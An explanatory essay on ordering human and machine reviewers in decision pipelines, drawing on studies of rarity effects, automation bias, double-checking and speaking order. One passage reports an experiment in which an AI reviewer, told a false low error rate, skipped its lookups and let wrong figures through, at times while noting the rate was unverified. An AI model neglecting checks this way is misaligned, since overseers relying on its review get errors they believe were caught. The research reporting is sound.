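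The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and mostly ran with extended reasoning switched off, so more capable ones may behave differently. But the comparison also makes sense for human reviewers, so an agency that adds one should compare the result with the draft and with what the reviewer and the machine would each have produced alone. In the earlier example with the new machine, only the comparison with the machine alone shows that the final reviewer is adding errors.

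### Which limits on editing are worth their cost?

An organization can reduce damage by making it harder for the reviewer to change decisions, but this will also block some repairs. The right balance depends on what share of the decisions reaching the reviewer are wrong. In the running example with the original machine, the reviewer receives about 25 right decisions for every wrong one, so cutting their damage rate by one percentage point prevents as many errors as raising their repair rate by about 25 points. If half of the decisions were wrong, a one-point cut in the damage rate would have the same effect as a one-point rise in the repair rate.

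Suppose the reviewer must name a specific error before changing a decision, and this rule halves their damage rate to 0.5 percent but lowers their repair rate from 60 to 50 percent. The rule reduces the errors left after review from 248 to 238 if the reviewer works after the machine, but increases them from 490 to 545 if the reviewer works alone on the original drafts. The case for restricting a reviewer is therefore strongest at the end of a good pipeline.

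Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models in the reading test. All five lowered average accuracy, but the smallest loss came from a neutral request to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Instructions that pushed the model to switch added more errors than corrections. But a strict rule against switching can prevent corrections altogether. Told to keep its previous answer unless it contained a concrete contradiction, OLMo-3-7B changed none of its 533 right answers in mathematics to wrong ones, but it also corrected none of its 786 wrong answers.

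Zhang also trained filters to predict, from the first answer, whether a revision was likely to help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading test, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising only those the filter selected raised it to 86.0 percent. For Qwen3-Coder-30B in causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, while using the filter left it at 56.1 percent. A filter that can't tell good revisions from bad ones prevents helpful revisions as well as harmful ones. Training a filter also requires examples with known answers.

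**Banning one kind of change.** Fildes and Goodwin estimate that if the manufacturers' planners could only have lowered forecasts, their adjustments would have reduced the average error by more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. Based on the 2006 figures, this seems to overstate the benefit. The error fell by 20.3 points for the lowered forecasts alone, whereas the 3.6 is an average over both raised and lowered forecasts. Averaged over both groups, the reduction under a ban would have been about 9 points. A ban would also have blocked every increase, though roughly two thirds were in the right direction. Fildes and Goodwin consider a complete ban unrealistic for most companies.

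**Letting the reviewer choose but not write.** Zhang and Shrestha had both models answer separately and used a small program as an arbiter to pick one of the answers. This was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one's work, and 2.7 points more accurate than the reverse. An arbiter can't produce a right answer when both answers it receives are wrong, but that mattered little here, because review by the stronger model brought a net gain of only 0.9 points on questions where the models, answering alone, were both right or both wrong. The program needed questions with known answers to learn from. A simple rule that always picked the more confident answer did worse than the stronger model alone.

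**Asking for reasons or approval.** In *Against Your Better Judgment?*, Fildes and Goodwin recommend that companies limit adjustments, require managers to justify them in writing, and check afterward whether they helped. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69 percent said their company recorded its reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Having to write a reason should deter planners who only want to tweak a number, and it is easy to do when there is real information behind the change. The hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool, yet they still overruled it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so requiring approval doesn't have to prevent good corrections. Stricter limits on the people who overrule most often are harder to get right. Hoffman and colleagues warn that restricting managers could demoralize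 them, and would be a mistake for those who have information the test doesn't capture.

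## How does a person's place in the sequence change how carefully they check?

A reviewer who works after a good check will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that reach them than they would at the start. They see fewer errors, know the work has already been checked, and have less to gain from a thorough search. Moving the reviewer to the start removes only some of these influences and adds another, because they then know a later check may correct or expose their mistakes.

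In the earlier calculation, 80 errors got through in either order because the reviewer was assumed to catch 60 percent of errors in both positions. If the reviewer caught only 50 percent after the machine, because errors are rarer there, 100 would get through instead of 80, and the order would matter.

### People miss more of what they rarely see

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in luggage and cancers in mammograms. All these tasks are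 visual, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in a judge who reads a draft for faulty reasoning.

When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also become more reluctant to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer targets. Some of this reluctance makes sense. In the running example, a reviewer sees 9 right decisions for every wrong one when going first, and about 43 when going second. If they care equally about misses and false alarms in both positions, they should want evidence nearly five times as strong before flagging a decision when they go second.

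Radiologists in one study missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

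The two readings differed in setting as well as prevalence, since one was real work and the other was obviously an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But people who know researchers are testing them may also look harder. The same doubt applies to the radiotherapy checklist test described earlier.

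False alarms fell from 27 percent of normal cases in the experiment to 20 percent in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If the radiologists had distinguished cancers from normal cases equally well in both settings and only demanded more evidence in the clinic, a standard signal-detection calculation predicts that they would have raised false alarms on about 10 percent of normal cases while missing 30 percent of cancers. The observed 20 percent suggests that they may also have become worse at telling the two apart, though 50 normal cases are too few to be sure. In a laboratory study that Evans and colleagues cite, Gur's team found that prevalence did not change this ability. The distinction matters because a stricter standard at least prevents some false alarms, while a loss of ability has no benefit.

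Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained airport screeners also miss rare targets. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-rays of five sets of bags. These weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better in that set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth, when weapons were rare again. How carefully someone looks may therefore depend on what they have seen recently as well as on the current error rate.

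Some experiments found a smaller effect or none. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more of the rarer lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) traces many misses to haste. People got used to answering that nothing was there and did so too quickly, but they often caught the mistake if they could correct their last answer. A reviewer who can reopen a decision might catch some errors in the same way.

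Making people slow down has not been enough, however. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven changes, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. Mind wandering might explain why extra time does so little. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded that it causes most misses of rare targets.

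The frequency of each type of error matters too. In a game that simulates baggage screening, players looking for 78 illegal items spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, if a machine removes nearly every wrong date from a stream of drafts, a later reviewer may stop noticing wrong dates. This does little harm while few get past the machine, but if a software update breaks it, many will reach a reviewer who may no longer notice them.

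Rarity can also lead people to flag too much rather than too little. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the low-prevalence effect with a tendency to widen a category as examples of it become rarer, and examines the role of feedback. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious error might start to treat harmless wording as one. If that reviewer also edits the text, the unnecessary changes would damage it at the stage where the least needs fixing.

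### Relying on whoever checked first

People often put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this happens when a person checks after a robot. The researchers asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards before them, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the participant moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person examined and for how long.

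The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each. The marks covered every defect in the first three blocks and all but five in the fourth. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, while people following the robot found 3.3.

The two groups seemed to work equally hard. Both uncovered about 90 percent of each image, and both sped up from roughly 19 seconds per image to 11 with practice. They also rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people following the robot were "looking but not seeing", meaning that they kept uncovering the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. Earlier experiments had found something similar. In one, most pilots looked at a cockpit display but failed to notice that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. If this explanation is correct, an agency can't judge how carefully a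 final reviewer checks by the time they spend or the pages they open.

The evidence is limited. The comparison rests on five defects, and the sample was large enough to detect only large differences in effort between the groups. The reported *p* value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about .07. The participants were students in a single laboratory session, and the robot only pretended to inspect the boards. Cymek and colleagues think loafing may be stronger in real workplaces, because people in a laboratory assume researchers are watching them.

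The experiment also can't separate reliance on the robot from the effect of rarity. By the end of the third block, people working alone had seen 72 defects that they had to find for themselves, while people following the robot had seen only defects it had already marked. The second group may have missed more in the fourth block because unmarked defects had been so rare, not because they relied on the robot. The marks might also have drawn their eyes away from the rest of the board. A final reviewer faces the same combination of conditions, so the result is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which cause an agency should address.

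Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person learned that their partner made almost no errors, they checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. In a different experiment, people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. The researchers found no difference in performance, although people tended to report trying least with the robot.

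Research on human teams has found that people loaf more when their partner performs well, when both partners do the same work, and when nobody can tell who contributed what. A final reviewer who repeats a reliable machine's checks meets the first two conditions. Having the reviewer sign the decision may counteract the third, but only if someone later traces errors back to the signature. An agency could avoid this duplication by giving the reviewer checks that the machine doesn't perform.

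### When checking less makes sense

A reviewer may also check less because a longer search isn't worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who receives a draft that contains an error with probability *q* and decides how many minutes, *V*, to spend checking it. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). The error takes *R* minutes to repair if the worker finds it and *c* minutes to deal with later if they don't.

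After *V* minutes, the probability that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is *q* × e^(−*V*/κ). Another minute of checking has about a 1/κ chance of finding that error, which would save *c* − *R* minutes. The worker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average, which happens when:

*q* × e^(−*V*/κ) = κ / (*c* − *R*)

The right side is the error rate below which the worker shouldn't check the draft at all. Above this threshold, the best checking time is κ multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of *q* to the threshold. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error means losing 600 minutes, so the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85 percent.

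The left side of the equation is also the share of drafts that go out wrong. A worker who checks for the best length of time therefore sends out 0.85 percent of drafts wrong, whether 5 or 50 percent were wrong to begin with. Improving the machine that writes the drafts saves the worker time, but it doesn't make the output more accurate until the machine is so good that checking is no longer worth the time.

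A little algebra extends the model to the running example. Suppose the machine catches 80 percent of wrong decisions and flags 5 percent of right ones, and the decisions it flags leave the queue. Assume also that the reviewer has Lijo's costs and raises no false alarms, that the machine is no more likely to miss the errors the reviewer misses than other errors, and that an error costs the same to repair whichever check finds it.

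| Order | Checking time per decision | Total review time | Reviewer's catch rate | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | 5.0 minutes | 723 hours | 63% | 74 |
| Reviewer first, relying on the machine | 4.3 minutes | 716 hours | 58% | 85 |
| Reviewer first, ignoring the machine | 12.3 minutes | 2,057 hours | 92% | 17 |

A reviewer who goes first and knows the machine comes next has as much reason to save effort as one who goes second. Only one in five of the errors the first reviewer misses will get past the machine, so the threshold for checking rises fivefold, to 4.2 percent. The two orders then take almost the same time and leave almost the same number of errors. The error counts differ slightly because the machine, when it goes first, removes 1,250 decisions from the reviewer's queue.

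Placing the human reviewer first leaves far fewer errors only if the reviewer works as though there were no later check. Compared with relying on the machine, working this way takes about 20 extra hours of review for each additional error stopped. That is too much time if a missed error loses 10 hours, as in Lijo's example, but not if it wrongly denies someone a disability award. An agency that wants this level of care has to give reviewers enough time and a reason to use it.

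If the worker in the model thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, and the true rate is above 8.5 percent, they finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner but cause a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra missed errors. If they think errors are ten times more common than they are, the loss is only about 7 minutes. A final reviewer can easily become too trusting, because they tend to judge the error rate by the errors they find, and they find fewer when they check less carefully.

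### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that each contained nine financial figures. Lijo had inserted one wrong figure into some of the briefs. Claude could look up lines in the companies' financial statements to check the figures. Its instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and a missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

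When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more at higher rates, but without the gradual increase the model predicts. In 96 percent of reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 percent, it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews, and at 10 percent or more, it always checked everything.

Lijo then gave the reviewer briefs with a true error rate of 30 percent but told it that the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups than when it knew the true rate, and it left a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs, up from none. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the mistake. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, the reviewer described the 3 percent rate as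 unverified and then checked nothing.

A record of lookups would have shown this neglect, whereas the mouse records in the circuit-board experiment showed nothing unusual. But Lijo tested only one reviewing model on one kind of task, and the model's instructions stated the time lost with each choice. The model may simply have used those figures to choose. The experiment doesn't show that people would respond the same way, since a judge rarely knows the error rate of the drafts or how many minutes a mistake would waste.

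### How later review changes earlier decisions

Professional tennis offers evidence about people who know that a machine may check them afterward. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed, and officials reversed the call if it was wrong. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' initial calls in 109 men's matches without these challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in all these matches, so the researchers could identify wrong calls that nobody challenged.

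| Mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review, before challenges | With review, after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, official called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, official called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The fall in initial mistakes from 13.9 to 12.5 may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between the matches, Almog and colleagues estimate the fall at 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. There was no sign that officials became less accurate overall because a machine could correct them, but on serves within 20 mm of the line, the share of wrong calls rose by 7.3 percentage points.

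The clearer change was in the type of mistake. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside, the share that they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 percentage points. Officials seem to have become more reluctant to call balls out, probably because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to reverse. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was really out, the point is usually over. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

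Officials also changed their calls during a match after a reversal, moving away from the mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed. They moved further if they had wrongly called a ball out. This makes it less likely that differences between tournaments explain the whole pattern. Still, nobody assigned the challenge system to tournaments at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments with matches in both groups, the shift in mistakes was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. They cite two studies of baseball's 2026 challenge system that also found changes in umpires' close calls.

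A shift in the type of error can make review less valuable even if the total number of errors falls. Almog and colleagues estimate that ignoring how officials respond to Hawk-Eye review overstates its value if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. Disability judges could face a similar imbalance because claimants rarely appeal full awards. A judge who wanted to avoid being overruled would therefore have a reason to award benefits in doubtful cases. An agency that counted only reversals might then conclude that its judges had become more accurate.

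### Would moving the reviewer earlier help?

The evidence is strongest for the effect of rarity, which has been found in many experiments and among professionals at work. Moving the reviewer ahead of the machine would weaken this effect but probably not remove it. In the running example, the prevalence of errors would rise from 2.3 to 10 percent, and 10 percent was the low-prevalence condition in Dewis and colleagues' experiment. If the original decisions contained few errors, the reviewer would see few errors at any point in the sequence.

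The reviewer could no longer rely on an earlier checker but could rely on the later one. The tennis officials show that this doesn't always make people careless. But a stadium crowd saw their mistakes, whereas a machine that quietly corrected a judge's draft would remove most of the embarrassment. The economic reason to check less would be just as strong, as the calculation with the two orders shows. The reviewer would probably have more incentive to avoid whichever mistake is most awkward to reverse, although judges whose rulings can be appealed already have that incentive.

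None of these studies put the same reviewers before and after the same machine, so we don't know how much moving a reviewer ahead of the machine would raise their catch rate. In the running example, at the earlier prices, putting the reviewer first costs $6,172 more. If their catch rate is 60 percent there and would be only 50 percent after the machine, the move stops 20 more errors, at about $309 each. If relying on the machine lowers their catch rate to 50 percent in the first position too, the agency spends the extra money and stops no more errors.

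## Should the reviewer judge before seeing the machine's answer?

A reviewer who judges first is less likely to copy the machine's mistakes, but also less likely to accept its corrections. Judging first is most useful when the machine is often wrong and someone can settle the disagreements well. The reviewer can stay at the final stage and still judge first, by reading the file and forming an opinion before opening the machine's answer and making the final decision.

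### Three ways to use the machine's answer

The reviewer sees the earlier stages' answers in informed review but not in blind review. An office can combine the two in different ways.

| Protocol | First | Then | Finally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The reviewer opens the case and the machine's answer together | The reviewer decides | |
| Judgment first | The reviewer records a provisional decision | The reviewer sees the machine's answer | The reviewer keeps or changes the decision |
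| Separate judgments | The reviewer and the machine each decide without seeing the other's answer | A program compares the two answers | An arbiter settles the cases where they differ |

Researchers often ask people to judge before seeing the machine's advice because this shows what the advice changed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person and rated their confidence. They then read one or more AI predictions with explanations and predicted again. An office that kept both of a reviewer's answers could count the errors the machine led the reviewer to fix and the errors it led the reviewer to make.

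Suppose the running example has 10,000 decisions to award or deny a benefit, and the machine gets 1,000 of them wrong. A reviewer who hasn't seen the machine's answers gets 15 percent wrong, whether or not the machine is right. The two disagree on 2,200 decisions. The machine is right in 1,350 of these and the reviewer in 850. Both are wrong in another 150 cases, but comparing their answers can't reveal these errors because the answers match.

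| What happens to the 2,200 disagreements | Remaining errors |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's answer always stands | 1,500 |
| The reviewer switches in 5 percent of them, always correctly | 1,390 |
| The machine's answer always stands | 1,000 |
| An arbiter picks the right answer in 80 percent of them | 590 |

The blind judgment improves on the machine alone only if an arbiter settles more than 61 percent of the disagreements correctly. The editor in the earlier example, who read each draft before judging it, repaired 60 percent of wrong decisions and left 490 errors. To leave fewer, the arbiter would have to be right about 85 percent of the time. But if seeing the drafts made the editor trust them more and repair only 30 percent, 790 errors would remain, and an arbiter who was right 71 percent of the time would do as well. Zhang and Shrestha's language models also did better when a program chose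 between two separate answers than when one model reviewed the other's.

### Veterinary radiologists who judged first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the answer-first and judgment-first protocols in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60 percent or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses, which they could then change. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labeled the X-ray marked it.

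| | Answer first | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

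"Clear-cut" here means the types of finding on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Radiologists who judged first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The AI alone was 94 percent accurate, so both groups would have done better overall by copying it.

The flag itself swayed people who saw it from the start. They marked 48 percent of findings with AI confidence just above the 60 percent cutoff, but 20 percent of those just below it. People who judged first marked 40 and 25 percent.

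Radiologists rarely changed an answer once they had committed to it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and only about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes mental effort. An agency that has reviewers judge first therefore can't assume that they will seriously consider the machine's answer when they see it.

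Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer were also less likely to want help when they disagreed with it. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for those who saw its answer from the start. For findings that needed immediate care, the shares were 9 and 22 percent. Overall, both groups wanted a second opinion on about 1 percent of findings, so judging first changed when radiologists asked for help more than how often. Some radiologists never asked, which makes these rates uncertain.

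Judging first didn't seem to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. The radiologists also had no patient histories and knew that their answers wouldn't affect any animal. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with non-experts. Judging first slightly improved accuracy in one, reduced reliance on wrong advice in another, and made no difference in the third.

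### How accurate must the machine be?

The results for clear-cut findings allow a rough estimate of when the reviewer should see the machine's answer from the start. Doing so raised accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right on a share *a* of findings, showing its answer first improves accuracy overall when:

2*a* > 4(1 − *a*), or *a* > 67%

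Rounding alone could put the threshold anywhere from about 50 to 83 percent, and the small sample adds more uncertainty. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error the reviewer copies from the machine does ten times as much harm as one the machine helps them avoid, the threshold rises to 95 percent.

The gain in accuracy when the AI was right came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists who saw its answer from the start missed 11 percent of the clear-cut findings, compared with 8 percent for those who judged first. That difference could be chance, but a clinic that worries mainly about missed disease has little reason to show the answer first.

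### Does experience protect reviewers from bad advice?

Experienced reviewers follow wrong advice less often, but in some experiments they still follow it a great deal. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

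| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), even the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

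These figures probably don't carry over directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. We therefore cannot tell how many mistakes they would have made anyway, or how much the correct suggestions helped.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 63 percent of readings without the AI, but in only 23 percent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent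 among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment doesn't prove that experts are immune to false alarms.

A machine can also mislead reviewers by missing a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. Unlike in the circuit-board experiment, the advice measurably changed where people looked. Asking them to think again at the end would be a harder way to correct that.

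Trust can grow with use, so a short experiment may not show how reviewers behave later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large hospital system that used AI to help detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's detections in the first year and 12 percent by the second, after which the rate stabilized. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. It's impossible to tell which from rejection rates without knowing which patients had clots. If an agency's reviewers start to overrule the machine less often, the agency should therefore test a sample of cases before concluding that the reviewers or the machine have improved.

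### Checks that are independent only on paper

Hospitals have long asked nurses to double-check medicines, and often require the two nurses to work independently, but nurses may rarely do so. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of them, but nurses carried one out for only 36, or 1 percent. For another 92.5 percent, one nurse told the other something that might influence the check, such as the name of the medicine. The rest received an incomplete check or none.

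Error rates were almost the same for doses that nurses double-checked (72 errors per 100 doses) and those they didn't (71). An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. Double-checking still showed no clear benefit after adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions. But almost all of these checks were informed, and the 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence would have helped.

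Other research on double-checking often has the same gap. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from informed ones. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the nurses worked independently. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to checking at all.

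In a 2026 randomized simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked medicines with planted errors, either alone or in pairs asked to check independently. Pairs caught 77.7 percent of the errors, compared with 66.3 percent for nurses checking alone. If each nurse in a pair had caught 66.3 percent and they had missed errors independently, the pair would have caught 88.6 percent, so pairs achieved about half of the gain that independence predicts.

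Nearly all of the benefit of pairing went to experienced nurses, who caught 63.2 percent of errors alone and 82.5 percent in pairs. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs caught 67.0 percent and individuals 73.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses caught about 26 percent more errors alone than as the first of two checkers. People who can't see each other's answers still know that someone else is checking, so they still have that reason to make less effort.

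Judgments can also lose their independence when the machine is given the reviewer's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes this danger. In one version of the system it describes, the AI first asked clinicians whether they wanted to share their own assessment. If they declined, it produced its own list of possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each. An agency that wants separate judgments must therefore keep the reviewer's notes out of the machine's input. Otherwise, the machine may agree with the reviewer because their opinion was part of its input.

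### Who should speak first?

When several reviewers give their opinions in turn, the order can determine which opinions they reveal. The Talmud has the junior judges of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, speak first in capital cases, so that senior judges don't influence them. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) uses a mathematical model to examine whether this is the best order.

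Each expert in the model has private evidence that points to the right answer with a known probability, and wants to appear well informed. If earlier speakers have made a case stronger than an expert's own evidence, any conflicting evidence the expert has is probably misleading. The expert therefore agrees with them whatever that private evidence suggests, and listeners learn nothing from the agreement.

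Evidence from an expert who is right with probability *r* multiplies the odds of an answer by *r*/(1 − *r*). In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, experts A, B, C and D are right 62.5, 64.3, 73.5 and 83.3 percent of the time, so their evidence multiplies the odds by 1.67, 1.8, 2.78 and 5. Suppose these four must decide a benefit claim, and awarding and denying it initially seem equally likely to be right. A, B and C have evidence for an award, while D has evidence for a denial. The combined evidence favors an award by 8.3 to 5.

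If the experts speak in order from weakest to strongest, A and B favor an award, which puts the odds at 3 to 1. C's evidence is worth only 2.78, so C would agree with them whatever that evidence showed, and the panel learns nothing from C's opinion. D then argues for a denial with evidence worth 5, which outweighs the 3, so the panel denies the claim.

If D speaks before C instead, the odds favor denial 5 to 3 after D's argument. C's evidence is now strong enough to change the result, so C reveals it and the panel makes the award. Working through every combination of evidence gives the panel's overall accuracy.

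| Order of speaking | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|
| D first, then the others in any order | 83.3% |
| A, B, C, D | 83.3% |
| A, B, D, C | 85.3% |
| All four at once, without hearing one another | 85.3% |

Putting the most expert person last does no better here than asking that person alone. Moving them one place earlier, or having everyone write down an opinion before the discussion, would prevent 197 errors in 10,000 decisions.

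No single order is best for every panel. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with five or more experts of similar ability, there may be no order that brings out all the useful evidence. In their model, when there are two experts, letting the stronger one speak first is never worse than the reverse. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a later thesis on a similar two-person model, also generally favors starting with the more expert person.

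The same reasoning applies to a reviewer and a machine. Suppose the machine is right 90 percent of the time and the reviewer 85 percent, so their evidence is worth odds of 9 and 5.7. In the model, a reviewer who sees the machine's answer always agrees with it. This does no harm if no one else will judge the case, since the machine is more likely to be right when the two conflict. But it matters if there is a second, equally accurate reviewer. Two such reviewers who independently reached the opposite answer would outweigh the machine by about 32 (5.7 × 5.7) to 9, but if both see its answer first, neither will contradict it.

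The model assumes that reviewers don't know which of their judgments are most reliable. When experts do know how good they are, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that speaking in turn can work better than speaking simultaneously. Weaker experts then tend to agree with the previous speaker, so a disagreement is more likely to come from a strong one. This supports informed review, because a reviewer who has read the machine's answer and still rejects it may have a better reason than one who reached a different answer without seeing it.

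UK breast screening provides some evidence that the order matters. Two people read each mammogram, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that they agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced. The second readers were therefore not fully independent, though the study found no harm to the service's results.

### A tool that waits for the pathologist

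The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized Paige Prostate, software that examines digital images of prostate biopsies for signs of cancer and gives its answer after the pathologist has looked. According to the FDA, the pathologist begins with an "initial diagnostic review" of the image. If the software detects suspicious tissue, it then marks the one location most likely to contain cancer so that the pathologist can look again. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)* leaves the final diagnosis to the pathologist, who should not base it solely on the software's output.

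The tool marks a place for the pathologist to look rather than giving a diagnosis to accept or reject. Its output is easy to check because the pathologist can examine the marked tissue directly. But a pathologist can review an image first without committing to an answer, and one who skims it because the software will point out anything suspicious gains little from going first. A laboratory could guard against this by having pathologists record a diagnosis before the software shows its mark.

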